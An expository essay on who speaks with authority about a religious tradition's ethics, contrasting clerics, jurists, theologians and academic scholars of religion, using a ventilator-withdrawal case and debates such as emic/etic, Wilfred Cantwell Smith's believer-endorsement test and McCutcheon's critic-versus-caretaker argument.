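# Clergy, jurists and academic scholars of religion as rival authorities on a tradition's ethics

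## Clerics, jurists, theologians and scholars of religion, and what each claims to know

Most religious traditions have more than one kind of expert on right and wrong. Some, such as priests, imams, rabbis, muftis and monastic elders, hold an office in the tradition or have trained in its law. Others study the tradition's texts, history and followers at universities, and many of them do not belong to it. The two groups overlap, and they often disagree about what a tradition teaches and who may speak for it. Hospitals, courts and journalists have long had to choose between them. Companies that build AI systems now face the same choice when they want a model to answer questions about religious ethics.

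In a common case, a man lies unconscious on a ventilator, his doctors expect no recovery, and someone asks whether Judaism allows them to switch the machine off. This could mean any of three different questions.

The person asking may want to know how many Jews would agree to withdrawal and what families in that position have chosen. A sociologist with a survey and some hospital records can answer that, and the answer may well differ between Haifa and Brooklyn. The question may instead be what the Talmud and the later law codes contain on hastening a dying person's death, which rabbis have applied those passages to ventilators, and where they disagree. Answering it requires languages and years of reading, but not belonging to the tradition. Or the man's daughter, who keeps Jewish law, may be asking what she must do tonight. A survey is no use to her, and neither is a fair summary of five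 rabbis' opinions if she cannot tell which of them to follow.

The answers to the three questions can differ. Most adherents may do what nearly every interpreter forbids, and a ruling that one family must follow may be a minority view in the literature. So an expert who answers one question very well may be unable to help with another.

### Four kinds of authority

A cleric holds a recognised religious office. Clerics train in a seminary, in a monastery or under an older cleric, and usually study ritual and the care of people as much as texts. They are appointed by a bishop, a congregation, a monastic community or, in some countries, the state. A jurist has learned to derive rulings from a tradition's legal sources, mostly by arguing over them for years with teachers and fellow students. Jurists need not hold any office, and their standing comes from other jurists and from the people who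 bring them questions. Many rabbis and imams are both clerics and jurists, but an imam who leads prayers competently may have little training in law.

A theologian reasons from within a faith and takes its sources as true. Theologians often hold university posts, and some need a church's approval as well as the university's. A scholar of religion studies a tradition by historical, philological or social-scientific methods, and may believe in it, in another religion or in none, since departments appoint on the basis of research.

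They also face different consequences for mistakes. Clerics answer to superiors and a congregation, and they lose posts for departing from doctrine or failing people, but rarely for getting a date wrong. Theologians have both academic and church audiences, and a book that impresses academic reviewers may lead a church to withdraw its author's permission to teach. A scholar of religion who misreads a medieval ruling on dying patients gets a hostile review, or perhaps is denied tenure. A jurist who misreads the same ruling may have let a man die who, by the jurist's own standards, should have lived. Other jurists will point out the error, questioners will go elsewhere, and many jurists also expect to answer for it before God.

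### Insiders and outsiders

These authorities are usually classified by whether they belong to the religion. In The Religious Studies Project's *The Insider/Outsider Problem* (2022), George Chryssides, a British scholar of religion, defines an insider as someone who follows the religion and an outsider as a non-believer who tries to make sense of it. Insiders may favour their own branch of the tradition and overlook what is problematic in it, and some outsiders never grasp what the religion means to anyone. Kim Knott, also a scholar of religion, counts theologians, rabbis, muftis and pandits (Hindu experts in Sanskrit learning) as insiders by definition in *İçeriden ve Dışarıdan Bakış Açıları* (2023), the Turkish translation of her 2005 handbook chapter. Scholars of religion can be insiders or outsiders.

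In a passage that Knott cites from a 1991 review of Western work on Sikhism, Darshan Singh argues that only someone who takes part in a religion and follows its discipline can grasp its deeper meaning. The Western scholars under review included the historian W. H. McLeod, who had already been accused of weakening the faith through his critical reading of Sikh texts. Almost a century earlier, the Dutch scholar Cornelis Tiele had rejected the opposite prejudice, that only a sceptic could study religion impartially. He thought a sincere believer could keep private faith and scholarly judgement apart.

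Singh's claim is easier to accept for prayer or meditation than for ethics. A scholar who does not keep the Sabbath can still find out which rabbis have permitted the withdrawal of a ventilator and on what grounds. Bruce Lincoln, an American historian of religions who also speaks in The Religious Studies Project's programme, treats believers' testimony as evidence that scholars should take seriously but not privilege. Wilfred Cantwell Smith, a Canadian scholar of religion, gave believers much more authority, holding that a statement about their faith is valid only if they agree with it.

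### Emic and etic

People often use *emic* and *etic* interchangeably with insider and outsider. An emic account uses the categories of the people it describes, while an etic account uses the observer's. Kenneth Pike, an American linguist who also worked for a Christian organisation that translates the Bible into lesser-known languages, coined both words in the 1950s from the endings of *phonemic* and *phonetic*.

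Phonetics classifies the sounds of human speech across all languages, while phonemics works out which differences between sounds matter to the speakers of one language. Mostowlansky and Rota (2020), in *Emic and etic*, illustrate this with the r in "great". A Scot and a Londoner pronounce it quite differently, but English speakers hear the same word, so the difference is only phonetic. Replacing the r in "rip" with an l produces a different word, so r and l are separate phonemes.

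Pike wanted to describe all behaviour this way. Two members of a parliament may make identical statements, one to get a bill passed and the other to block it by using up debating time. Their acts are the same in an etic description but different in an emic one. Similarly, a camera would show only a doctor's hand moving a ventilator switch. Whether the doctor has killed the patient or removed an obstacle to a death already under way is an emic distinction, and rulings in both Judaism and Catholicism depend on it. Pike saw etic description mainly as a starting point, from which the observer gradually replaces general categories with the ones that people inside the system use.

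Marvin Harris, an American anthropologist who looked for the material causes of culture, adopted the terms "emic" and "etic" in the 1960s but changed how etic analysis was used. Harris (1976), in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, calls a statement emic if it rests on distinctions that the actors find meaningful or appropriate, and etic if it rests on distinctions that the community of scientific observers judges appropriate. He treated etic analysis as a source of findings, not just a preliminary step, and those findings might contradict what the actors would report.

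In one of Harris's cases, farmers in southern India, where the Hindu prohibition on slaughtering cattle was dominant, told him that they treated and fed all their calves alike. The figures showed that male calves were much more likely to die, which the farmers explained by saying that males were weaker. Harris concluded, as Mostowlansky and Rota recount, that the farmers had no use for male draught animals and were culling them by pulling them off their mothers' teats. By the farmers' own (emic) account, nobody was killing calves. Neither a survey of their beliefs nor any amount of reading in Hindu scripture would have revealed the practice.

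Harris also did not think that observers could work out the emic side by guessing. In a small Brazilian town he noticed children going to school in one shoe. A stranger might reasonably infer that they liked going barefoot, but when Harris asked, the families told him that two shoes were better and that siblings were sharing a pair to save money.

Pike and Harris debated the terms "emic" and "etic" in Phoenix in 1988, before about six hundred anthropologists. Pike objected that scholars are a community too, so their etic categories are only the emic categories of science. Harris granted that scientists have their own emic view but thought it special because it helped build general theories that evidence could test. He warned that without this difference there could be no science of social life. Scholars of religion have also had reason to worry about Pike's point. Knott reports the complaint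 that much supposedly neutral theory about religion relies on Christian categories.

Mostowlansky and Rota (2016), in *A Matter of Perspective?*, use insider and outsider to distinguish observers, and emic and etic to distinguish the categories used in an account. Harris had already seen that informants can supply either emic or etic descriptions, depending on whose categories frame the conversation. For example, people give an emic list when asked to name those who matter in their lives, and an etic list when asked to recall everyone they dealt with, important or not.

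A Catholic nurse who counts how many Catholic families on her ward agree to withdrawing treatment, by age and income, is an insider giving an etic account. An atheist historian who explains how Catholic moralists distinguish "ordinary" treatment, which a patient must accept, from "extraordinary" treatment, which a patient may refuse, is an outsider giving an emic one. Sutcliffe, in *The Emics and Etics of Religion*, argues that everyone can produce both kinds of account and move between them. If so, a hospital board that wants a description in the tradition's own terms has to ask for one, even when its adviser is a believer.

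### How close the scholar stands

Russell McCutcheon, a scholar of religion who thinks many of his colleagues act as caretakers of the traditions they study, sorted scholars' responses to the insider/outsider problem into four groups in a 1999 reader. The empathetic response came from phenomenologists such as the Dutch scholar Gerardus van der Leeuw, who tried to re-live a religious experience in imagination while leaving aside whether the belief behind it was true. Explanatory scholars keep their distance and treat religion as a social institution like any other, with causes that believers may not recognise. Neutral scholars rely on what insiders report without judging its truth, an approach the British scholar Ninian Smart called methodological agnosticism. Reflexive scholars also study themselves, asking how their own sex, class, faith or nationality shapes what they find.

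Suppose a family refuses to let doctors withdraw a father's ventilator. Scholars of religion might study the refusal in four ways, none of which involves telling the family what to do. An empathetic scholar tries to understand what it is like to believe that a father's life is not his children's to end. An explanatory scholar checks whether distrust of the hospital predicts refusal better than doctrine does. A neutral scholar only records the family's reasons, while a reflexive scholar also considers what the family left out because the interviewer came from a university.

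Knott measures distance instead of method, on a scale of four roles:

| Role | Position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete observer | Outsider who avoids taking part | Leon Festinger and colleagues on a prophecy group |
| Observer as participant | Outsider who joins in openly | Eileen Barker on the Unification Church |
| Participant as observer | Insider who studies the community with some distance | Samuel Heilman on his own synagogue |
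| Complete participant | Insider who writes as one | Fatima Mernissi on women in Islam |

The four roles come from two sociologists of the 1950s, Junker and Gold. Gold meant all four to describe outside researchers, so his "complete participant" was a sociologist pretending to belong. Knott uses the term for actual believers.

The outer positions are hard to hold. Festinger's team of psychologists sent observers posing as seekers into a group to watch what happened when its prophecy failed. The members questioned the newcomers, took them for messengers from the group's supernatural Guardians, and became surer of their beliefs as a result. Barker, a sociologist, lived in the centres of the movement she studied without ever hiding that she was not a member, and found that she could ask its leaders questions no follower would dare to.

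Mernissi was a Muslim feminist sociologist without the formal training of the religious scholars. She challenged later readings hostile to women by going back to the reports of Muhammad's sayings, which those scholars also treat as authoritative. The editor of an Islamic journal accused her of lying about the tradition. Both were insiders, so belonging to the tradition could not settle which of them was right about it.

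Heilman was one of many hybrid figures, both an Orthodox Jew and a professor of sociology. He described this as a double life in which he played down one role while he was in the other. He believed he could give a fuller picture of his synagogue than any outsider. Yet when he joined a traditional study circle in Jerusalem, partly as a religious duty and partly as research, his habit of observing made him feel apart from it. Jo Pearson, who studied British Wicca as an initiate, is more positive about combining the roles, and thinks that scholarship on religions that admit only initiates needs insiders who can move between the two.

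A monk who edits ancient manuscripts for a university press is a hybrid too, and so is a rabbi with a doctorate in Jewish history. Neither has a fixed place on Knott's scale. The monk is a complete participant when he teaches novices how to live, but when he dates a manuscript he is doing work that an unbeliever could check. The rabbi may publish an article showing that earlier authorities disagreed over the treatment of the dying, then tell a family which side to follow. The capacity in which such people are speaking matters more than who they are, and they do not always make it clear.

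### Whether to drop the distinction

Some scholars want to drop the categories of insider and outsider, partly because some people are both. Gregg and Chryssides's *Relational Religious Lives* argues that the distinction is untenable given how people practise religion from day to day, and proposes a continuum of relations instead. Peter Collins, who wrote about a Quaker meeting, attributes the distinction to an old picture of society as a row of separate buildings, where a person can be in only one at a time. In his view, everyone who takes part in a meeting, believer or not, helps to make its shared story.

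Jeppe Sinding Jensen's *Revisiting the Insider-Outsider Debate* (2011) goes furthest, treating the debate as a pseudo-problem. According to the summary in Embodied Philosophy's *What's not Etic about an Emic Perspective?*, Jensen finds no theory behind the insider-outsider distinction, only a "myth of the subjective" that religious experience is private and closed to observers. He adds that the distinction serves to exclude people. *Invisible Fences* offers some support for this from Jewish Studies, describing academic institutions that treat Jewish scholars' research as more authentic than that of their non-Jewish colleagues.

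These arguments seriously weaken the idea that belonging to a religion guarantees understanding it. But they concern who can know and describe a religion. The daughter at the hospital could agree with Jensen on every point and still need a rabbi whose ruling she is prepared to follow. A professor who has read more of the relevant law than that rabbi can tell her what it contains, but she has no obligation to follow the professor's advice.

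## Must believers accept a description of their religion for it to be valid?

Many scholars of religion show a draft to the people it describes. In his 1959 essay *Comparative Religion*, Smith went further and proposed that a statement about a religion is valid only if believers in it can acknowledge it. He expected his colleagues to find the idea revolutionary. If this rule, which we can call the believer-endorsement test, is right, an outsider who describes Muslim or Catholic ethics needs the agreement of Muslims or Catholics, however well that outsider reads the sources.

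Smith had worked towards the rule for years. Stevens (1985), in *Wilfred Cantwell Smith's Concept of Faith*, recounts a 1949 lecture in which Smith compared some historians of religion to flies on the outside of a goldfish bowl, who measure the fish's scales accurately but never ask how it feels to be a goldfish. At McGill University in Montreal, Smith directed an institute of Islamic studies where half the teachers and half the students had to be Muslims, so that someone in the room could always object.

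### Smith's argument

Smith's argument starts by distinguishing a religion from its doctrines, institutions, symbols and rites, which he calls the "externals of religion". He holds that the religion itself is what these things mean to the people who live by them, and he calls that meaning faith. On this view, anyone who studies a religion is studying people.

Smith's next premise is that nobody can observe faith directly. Scholars infer it from what believers write, make and do, and they can also ask believers about it. But believers are always better placed than the scholar to judge whether the inference is correct. Smith says non-Christians could write an authoritative history of the church, but they could never refute Christians about what the Christian faith is. In his view, a description that believers cannot recognise must be of something other than their faith.

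Suppose a social worker writes that a family won't let doctors switch off the father's ventilator because the family thinks God is punishing him. The family members read the note, and none of them believes this. On Smith's view, the note does not describe their faith at all, even if the social worker found the idea in a respectable book about their religion.

Smith also had a practical reason. Books and articles about Buddhists and Muslims now reached the people they described. A 1951 piece on Islam in *Time* magazine gave so much offence that more than one Muslim country banned the magazine for a while. Smith preferred the approach of W. Montgomery Watt, whose 1953 biography of Muhammad introduced quotations from the Qur'an with "the Qur'an says" rather than "God says" or "Muhammad says". A Muslim, a Christian and an unbelieving historian can all accept that wording.

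Smith exempted the externals of religion from this test. An outsider can discover facts about a religion's history that insiders do not know and may refuse to accept. He also restricted believers' authority to the present, because religions change and few believers recognise this. In a note he narrowed this authority further, making each believer the final authority "only for himself". In another note he required scholars to check what believers tell them against texts and other evidence.

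Smith also denied that believers' assent proves a statement true, because a scholar can win it by flattery. Scholars need not repeat what believers already say. Some Muslims told Smith in private that Kenneth Cragg, an Anglican priest, had explained Islam to Christians better than any modern Muslim had.

### Kristensen's stronger version

W. Brede Kristensen, a Norwegian who taught the history of religion at Leiden from 1901 to 1937, had already gone further than Smith. Morgan (1996), in *The Authority of Believers in The Study of Religions*, quotes his claim that "there exists no other religious reality than the faith of the believer". In the passage Morgan quotes, Kristensen told scholars to rely exclusively on believers' testimony, with no exception even for history. He thought that scholars whose opinion of a religion differs from the believers' own are talking only about themselves.

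Kristensen was reacting against nineteenth-century scholars who compared religions to rank them, often with Christianity at the top. In *Fenomenologia da Religião* (2024), a Portuguese translation of the opening chapter of his lectures, he objects that believers never regard the value of their religion as relative. He also accepts that historians can understand a religion only approximately, since they cannot become Muslims to understand Islam, and if they could, their study would be over.

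Kristensen did not keep to his own rule. Much of his work concerned ancient religions, whose followers could no longer testify and had often left a rite unexplained because its meaning was obvious to them. He filled these gaps by comparing religions. For example, Greek and Roman sources contain little about why a king counted as divine, so he used the fuller evidence from Egypt and Babylon to reach an explanation that may have been right but that no Greek ever acknowledged.

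Kristensen did not always trust living believers. Sharma (1991), in *Humanistic versus Social-Scientific Approaches to Religion*, defends both Kristensen and Smith, but quotes Kristensen's admission that believers often rationalise their rites when questioned. Their explanations are sincere, he says, but may have nothing to do with their real religious attitude. In his account, the scholar has to decide which testimony expresses faith and which is rationalisation.

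Morgan, who taught the study of religions at Oxford, keeps Kristensen's principle as a check on scholars but thinks few of her colleagues would accept the word "exclusively".

### Which believers count

Morgan used to tell her students to ask Theravada Buddhist monks why their robes are saffron. One monk said that the colour recalls autumn, and so change and decay. Another said that it is unfashionable, which suits people who have renounced the world. Morgan would have answered that saffron is the colour of the holy life in India. These answers are compatible, since each monk is reporting what the robe means to him.

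Other disagreements are harder to accommodate because believers themselves differ over the same description. In South India a young Hindu woman told Morgan's group that Western scholars were wrong and insensitive to call the lingam, the emblem of the god Shiva, a phallic symbol. She had learned that it expresses the idea of God beyond form. But when the presenter of a 1970s BBC series, in front of a lingam in a Hindu temple, asked Shivesh Thakur, also a Hindu, whether it would be wrong to see something remotely sexual in it, Thakur said it would not.

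Pals (1992), in *Explanation, Social Science, and the Study of Religion*, thinks it is virtually impossible to portray Hinduism in a way that Hindus in general will recognise as their own, because they disagree about which gods, rites and paths offer the best release. This view carries some weight because Pals sides with those who want scholars to take the believer's point of view.

Smith could reply that each believer is an authority only on his or her own faith. That saves the test, but the test then applies only to descriptions of what individual Hindus believe, not of what Hinduism teaches. People who ask about a religion's ethics usually want to know more than that. One could instead follow the majority or defer to the learned, but either choice settles in advance which believers matter. Smith himself wrote that the historian takes a religion as he finds it, and he would not let educated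 Muslims dismiss the Islam of the villages as unreal.

Requiring believers to accept a description also risks excluding what former members know. A colleague of Morgan's was teaching a sympathetic class on the Hare Krishna movement when he found that a student had left it in bad circumstances and knew its corruption at first hand. Current members might have rejected everything this man said. If a description is valid only when current members accept it, a religious organisation can block the accounts of its best-informed critics.

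Some believers would not accept Smith's first premise. Clive Lawton, then director of the organisation Jewish Continuity, told Morgan's students that the language of "faith" is Protestant in origin and misses that Judaism is a way of life and a birthright. Muslims have told Morgan something similar about "religion", although another Muslim writer she edited calls belief Islam's first requirement. Smith's test depends on identifying a religion with the faith of its members, and that identification itself seems to fail the test when applied to Judaism.

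### Whether believers know their own motives

People usually know best what a rite means to them, but they may be much worse at judging why they perform it. The South Indian farmers whom Harris studied could have sincerely believed that cattle were sacred and still have been wrong, or less than candid, about why their male calves were dying.

Robert Segal, an American scholar of religion, based a general defence of reductionism on cases where people's own explanations are not enough. In *Misconceptions of the Social Sciences* (1990), he imagines a murderer who kills ten people at random and says that God ordered it. A psychoanalyst would not accept this as the full explanation, but would treat it as part of what has to be explained.

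Segal treats prayer in the same way. The direct explanation is that people pray because they believe in God, and no social scientist needs to deny this. The social scientist then asks why they believe, and the answer may involve childhood, class or something else the believers have never considered. A congregation that gathers to worship may also reinforce divisions of class or race without intending to. Segal calls an explanation reductive when it departs from the believer's own account of how their religiosity arose or what it does for them.

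### Two kinds of reduction

Wayne Proudfoot, an American philosopher of religion, drew a distinction in *Religious Experience* (1985) that gives believers authority over how their experiences and practices are described, but not over how they are explained. Descriptive reduction, which he thought a mistake, is the failure to identify an experience, emotion or practice as the person concerned would describe it. Explanatory reduction, which he thought legitimate, is explaining it in terms that the person does not use and might reject.

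His example is a hiker who mistakes a fallen tree trunk for a bear. Any description of the hiker's fear has to mention a bear, because the hiker is not afraid of a tree trunk. But the tree trunk explains the fear, even if the hiker rejects that explanation.

A woman might say that God told her to forgive her brother. A psychologist who reports only that she felt calmer about him has left out what she experienced. If the psychologist reports that she experienced a command from God and then explains it by her upbringing, the description is accurate, and her disapproval of the explanation does not refute it. Proudfoot accused scholars who objected to both reductive descriptions and reductive explanations of using a "protective strategy" to shield religion from explanation.

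Describing an experience and explaining it are not completely separate. The woman's sense that the feeling came from God is part of what she reports, not something she added afterwards, so the psychologist is contradicting her about something important. She is entitled to argue back, but she has no more authority than anyone else about what caused the feeling. The psychologist also needs evidence, and cannot just assume that a secular explanation must be right.

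Segal thought that defenders of the believer's viewpoint had confused the person being studied with the person doing the studying. In *Religionists' Misconceptions*, Segal (1992) points out that biographers do not rely only on their subject's autobiography, and that literary critics do not treat authors as the only interpreters of their books. Under Kristensen's rule, he wrote, "Study becomes hagiography". Bruce Lincoln later made a similar complaint in his theses on method.

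Sharma replies that social scientists consult believers when they collect data but not when they interpret it. He wants only to leave room for another kind of study, which aims at conclusions believers can accept. Segal could allow such studies, but he would count them as data collection.

Pals has a better objection. He notices that Segal repeatedly grants that religious reasons matter but never treats them as the main explanation. Marxist historians have explained the Protestant Reformation as class struggle, and others have traced it to the ambitions of rulers such as Henry VIII. Pals wants scholars of religion to argue that quarrels over scripture drove events, and to let the evidence decide. He does not think that whatever a Hindu or Muslim says about their religion is therefore true. His approach treats believers' reasons as a serious hypothesis about causes, which seems right, but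 it does not let believers veto rival explanations.

Segal and Pals also disagreed about whether explaining a belief can discredit it. Segal argued that if people project God onto the world out of a wish, the belief is unlikely to be true, because the world seldom matches our wishes. Pals replied that Julius Caesar ruled before Octavius even if Pals learned this by rote in the sixth grade. The dispute matters little for deciding what a religion teaches, because a tradition can still teach a moral rule that a historian has shown began by serving landowners.

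Scholars who claim to speak for believers can also give descriptions that believers would reject. Mircea Eliade, a Romanian historian of religions, claimed only to present the religious person's own view. But he also held, as Segal observes in *Are Historians of Religions Necessarily Believers?*, that believers are often unaware of the full meaning of their symbols, and that even avowed atheists behave religiously without knowing it, which few atheists would accept.

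### Whether the test reaches ethics

Smith designed the test for faith, which he distinguished from externals such as doctrines and institutions. Much of what a religion teaches about right and wrong therefore falls outside faith as he defined it. For example, Catholic moralists distinguish ordinary from extraordinary treatment in their writings, and a scholar can accurately report this even if most Catholics have never heard of the distinction. But the test does apply to a description of what the distinction means to a Catholic deciding about her mother's care.

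A norm is also supposed to hold for people who dislike it. If a religious obligation were valid only when every adherent acknowledged it, one person could abolish it by disagreeing. Morgan makes a related point about Kristensen's view that the believer is always right. When a member of one religious community in Northern Ireland kills a member of another, the scholar has to report the killer's reasons accurately, but does not have to accept that the killing was right. The scholar also does not have to accept the killer's opinion that his religion permits it, since other members may have good grounds for disagreeing.

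Smith once extended his principle to norms. Stevens records that Smith, writing about Pakistan in 1951, said that only a Muslim had the right to expound what an Islamic state should be. This excludes outsiders but doesn't help in choosing between two Muslims who want different constitutions.

In a note to the 1959 essay, Smith held that outsiders can understand a great religion only if they approach it with humility and love, but he admitted that this could not be true of fascism. His reason was that the Germans he admired had rejected Nazism, while the Hindus and Muslims he admired had remained Hindus and Muslims. So he had already made a moral judgement about which movements deserved a sympathetic hearing, without asking their members.

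### One tradition and three statements

The test of believers' acceptance works for Buddhist views of caste. B. R. Ambedkar, the leader of India's untouchables at independence, converted to Buddhism in 1956, and his followers practise a form of Buddhism that rejects untouchability. Richard Gombrich, a British scholar of Buddhism whom Morgan quotes at length, has written about how this form relates to the Buddha's teaching.

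Gombrich makes the historical claim that the Buddha did not try to abolish caste. On his reading of the texts, the Buddha wanted to help individuals leave society and held that social inequality was irrelevant to salvation. Gombrich calls it a "serious anachronism" to present the Buddha as a sort of socialist. Many of Ambedkar's followers would refuse to accept his claim about caste. Applying Kristensen's rule to them would make the claim invalid, but Smith's exemption for history would allow it. Their refusal is a good reason to reread the texts, particularly as socially engaged Buddhists cite texts of their own, but it cannot settle what happened in ancient India.

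Smith's test works as he intended on the statement "For Ambedkar's followers, being a Buddhist means rejecting untouchability." If the followers said that it missed the point of their conversion, the author would have to rewrite it. A Sri Lankan monk's disagreement would not count against it, because the statement is not about him.

The followers would certainly agree that Buddhists ought to reject untouchability, which shows that they accept the norm but not that it binds Buddhists elsewhere. Nor would a Buddhist who defended caste refute the norm by objecting to it. Gombrich offers a different kind of support. The Buddha compared his teaching to a raft, which nobody carries after crossing the river, and Gombrich infers that Buddhist doctrine leaves room for this sort of innovation. He adds that the followers are wrong if they claim to be saying no more than the Buddha did. Whether the raft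 simile can justify a social duty is a question of interpretation, which counting who agrees will not answer.

A weaker version of Smith's test still holds in these cases. It requires a statement about what a teaching or practice means to a named group to be recognisable to members of that group. If it is not, the author should correct it or explain why members reject it, using evidence other than the theory they have rejected. Otherwise, a scholar can treat every denial as further proof of an unconscious motive. Hindu critics made this charge against a psychoanalytic study of the saint Ramakrishna. The weaker version does not cover historical facts, causal explanations or norms. Segal could accept it without giving up reductionism, since he needs an accurate account of what believers think before he can explain it.

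## Should scholars of religion protect traditions or criticise them?

Scholars who have described a religious norm accurately may still disagree about whether to explain it sympathetically to people who might otherwise misjudge it or to investigate how it gained power over people. Russell McCutcheon argued in a 1997 article, and again in his book *Critics Not Caretakers* (2001), that only such investigation is a scholar's job.

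A caretaker, in his sense, is a scholar who conveys and protects a tradition's understanding of itself. A critic explains that understanding as something people have made, in terms its adherents may well reject. Critics need not be hostile to religion or think that a particular norm is bad. When someone claims that God or an eternal law requires something, the caretaker passes the claim on as the tradition's teaching, while the critic asks who is making it and what happens if people believe it.

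### McCutcheon's argument

The 1997 article urged scholars of religion to become public intellectuals, but told them to historicise and not to theologise. It stirred up a storm in parts of the field, as Henking recalls in *Who is the Public Intellectual?*

McCutcheon assumes that religious claims are human claims to authority. A preacher who says that scripture forbids something is asking other people to obey, however sincerely he believes it. A professor who repeats the preacher's claim as "what Christianity teaches" lends it the standing of a doctorate and a university, and denies that standing to Christians who disagree. McCutcheon concludes that scholars should explain how such claims acquire authority instead of adding to that authority.

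In the interview *Religion Scholar Versus Advocate* (2013), Michael Kessler asked McCutcheon whether scholars should clear up misconceptions about religions. McCutcheon asked whose misconceptions these were. Over the years, evangelical students in Tennessee, Missouri and Alabama had told him in all seriousness that Roman Catholics are not Christians. If he corrected them, he argued, he would be enforcing one orthodoxy against another. He would rather study how Christians draw the boundary and what they gain by it. He would likewise study the distinction between Sunni and Shi'a Islam rather than treat them as two fixed things.

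This example is less troublesome than he suggests. He could tell the students that Catholics call themselves Christians and that many Protestant churches accept Catholic baptisms. Both are facts about what people say and do, and neither settles the theological dispute.

McCutcheon also argues from the limits of expertise. His doctorate covers theories of religion and the history of the English-speaking field. He cannot read Korean, so he would not pronounce on the study of religion in South Korea, and he sees even less reason for anyone to consult him on how everyone ought to live. Before the 2012 meeting of the American Academy of Religion, the field's main professional body in North America, prominent scholars wrote to its board about whether workers at a conference hotel could unionise, claiming a moral responsibility as members of the academy. McCutcheon replied that members, as members,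 have only professional responsibilities, such as citing properly and not falsifying research, and that some of them probably wanted to break the unions.

The point about expertise works well against professors who make grand statements about justice, but less well against someone who has studied one body of religious law for thirty years and says what it implies for a new case, because that scholar has the relevant expertise. To argue that even this scholar shouldn't answer, McCutcheon has to rely on his objection to scholars taking sides.

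### Lincoln's theses

Bruce Lincoln had set out a similar position in *Theses on Method* (1996), thirteen short theses he first presented at the academy's 1995 meeting in Philadelphia. He defines religion as discourse about eternal things that claims an equally eternal authority, and history as discourse about temporal things in a fallible human voice. He therefore argues that historians should ask of a scripture what they would ask of any speech: who is speaking, to whom and with what interests, and who wins or loses if the audience is persuaded. He calls reverence "a religious, and not a scholarly virtue."

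In his last thesis, Lincoln warns that scholars who let the people they study define the terms in which they will be understood have stopped working as scholars. They may have become friends or advocates, which he considers respectable, or cheerleaders, which he does not. His view rules out the believer-endorsement test, at least as a test of explanations.

Lincoln's eighth thesis, which matters more to someone asking about ethics, is that scholars mistake the dominant part of a group for the whole. They do this when they define Hinduism by texts that Brahmins wrote, or treat the statements of male elders as the religion of the Nuer, a people of South Sudan. They then repeat their informants' distortions. A caretaker who asks a community's leaders what it teaches will hear the leaders' version and may never learn that other versions exist.

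Lincoln also held that scholarship should be examined as closely as religion. *Bruce Lincoln's "Theses on Method"* (2006), by the British scholar of religion Timothy Fitzgerald, puts that thesis first and applies it to Lincoln's own writing.

### Orsi and the preacher with the rattlesnake

Robert Orsi, an American historian of Catholicism, agrees that his discipline has protected religion, but thinks it has protected only the kind its members liked. In *Snakes alive*, Orsi (1998) traces this preference to American colleges that taught a broad, nonsectarian morality to attract Protestants of every denomination. The academic study of religion developed in this setting and adopted the colleges' idea that true religion is rational, tolerant and good for people. Scholars classed much of the rest as sects, magic or fundamentalism. Orsi thinks that religion at its root has nothing to do with morality,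 and that the same impulses can make the same people both compassionate and destructive.

His main example is Dennis Covington, a journalist who spent two years among snake-handling Christians in southern Appalachia and eventually handled snakes himself. On his last evening with them, at a church in Kingston, Georgia, a minister he regarded as a spiritual father berated his young female photographer for usurping a man's role. Covington stood up to defend women's spiritual equality, and the minister silenced him. Then a preacher called Punkin Brown slung a timber rattlesnake across his own shoulders and delivered a furious sermon against women. Covington portrayed Brown as a grunting, grotesque figure and concluded that the dispute had been about "the nature of God".

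Orsi thinks Covington used this ending to push the handlers back to the margins, where most readers had already placed them. Brown reasoned that if the Bible was wrong about women, it might also be wrong that believers could handle poisonous snakes unharmed, and then the handlers would die. Covington could have used his revulsion as a reason to look further into Brown's anger and his own attraction to the snakes.

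Orsi contrasts him with David Haberman, who walked a Hindu pilgrimage in northern India on blistered feet. At a stone said to bear the god Krishna's footprint, Haberman noticed attendants collecting money and began to have doubts. Then he saw women touch their heads to the stone, weep and embrace one another, and he came to think his questions were inappropriate. In this approach, which Orsi calls "suspensive", the scholar stays in the relationship, puts off judgement and lets his or her own world look strange.

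A critic would want those questions back. Who collects the money is just what Lincoln would ask, and the women's tears do not answer it. McCutcheon later criticised Orsi's work in a chapter on the cost of saving others from themselves, *It's a Lie. There's No Truth in It! It's a Sin!*

The historian of religion Stephen Prothero complained that Orsi never judged anything, and asked scholars to add "a bit of judgment" to their expertise. Orsi answered in 2004 that he had never told scholars to endorse every practice, and that paying attention to people does not mean converting to their ways. He also gave examples of the damage judgement had done. Scholars in the early twentieth century who called African American religion "emotional" and "irrational" had, in his view, helped people to defend lynching, and Punkin Brown's health and reputation had suffered after Covington's book.

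Orsi had already conceded in 1998 that scholars cannot abandon their deepest values or "tolerate the intolerable". But scholars need some standard to recognise what is intolerable, and attentiveness does not provide one.

### Omer's critical caretaker

Atalia Omer, who studies religion and peacebuilding, argues in *Can a Critic Be a Caretaker too?* (2011) that a scholar can be both critic and caretaker. She considers McCutcheon's critic crucial to what the study of religion can contribute to work on conflict. But she argues that changing a conflict, or the injustice beneath it, also requires constructive work with people's histories, memories and theological resources. She calls a scholar who combines criticism with this constructive work a "critical caretaker".

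In the interview *Critical Caretaking in the Context of Peacebuilding* (Ford, 2024), the interviewee distinguishes the critic, who questions categories and names, from the caretaker, who interprets and reimagines. Her course on displacement in Israel and Palestine, which she teaches with a Palestinian colleague, Hilary Rantisi, includes both kinds of work. Students examine how a dominant narrative sets Arabs against Jews, although for centuries some people were both. They also study the displacement of Arab Jews alongside that of Palestinians, in the hope of imagining a different future.

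McCutcheon answers that scholars like Omer treat justice and peace as if everyone already knew what the words meant. If she argued for one meaning against its rivals, he says, she would become a social critic and the idea of a critical caretaker would no longer work. Stewart (2018), in *A Logico-Indigenous Critique of Atalia Omer's Critical Caretaker Binary*, goes further and calls combining critic and caretaker illogical and ethically negligent. His example is Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the residential schools for Indigenous children. He holds that critical caretaking would do violence to Indigenous people that strictly separating the roles could avoid.

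The charge of illogic is hard to accept, because a person can trace how a teaching arose and then propose a better reading of it. McCutcheon's question about justice is more difficult, since somebody has to choose which memories and texts to revive. Omer chooses with a particular idea of peace in mind, but a nationalist rabbi could also expose the history of an interpretation he disliked, recover an older one, and reach the opposite political conclusions.

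### Whether scholars may argue about norms

McCutcheon and Lincoln both rely on a firm contrast between scholars and the people they study. José Cabezón, a scholar of Tibetan Buddhism, thinks the discipline has drawn such contrasts too easily. In *The Discipline and Its Other* (2006), he traces the discipline's history as a series of encounters with religious others, in which one simple dichotomy after another proved inadequate. Lincoln's contrast between eternal and fallible voices fits some religious experts badly. Rabbinic texts record minority opinions beside the majority's, and a rabbi who weighs them also speaks in a fallible human voice. Cabezón's objection still allows for a difference between studying a religion and living by it, as long as no one treats that difference as simple.

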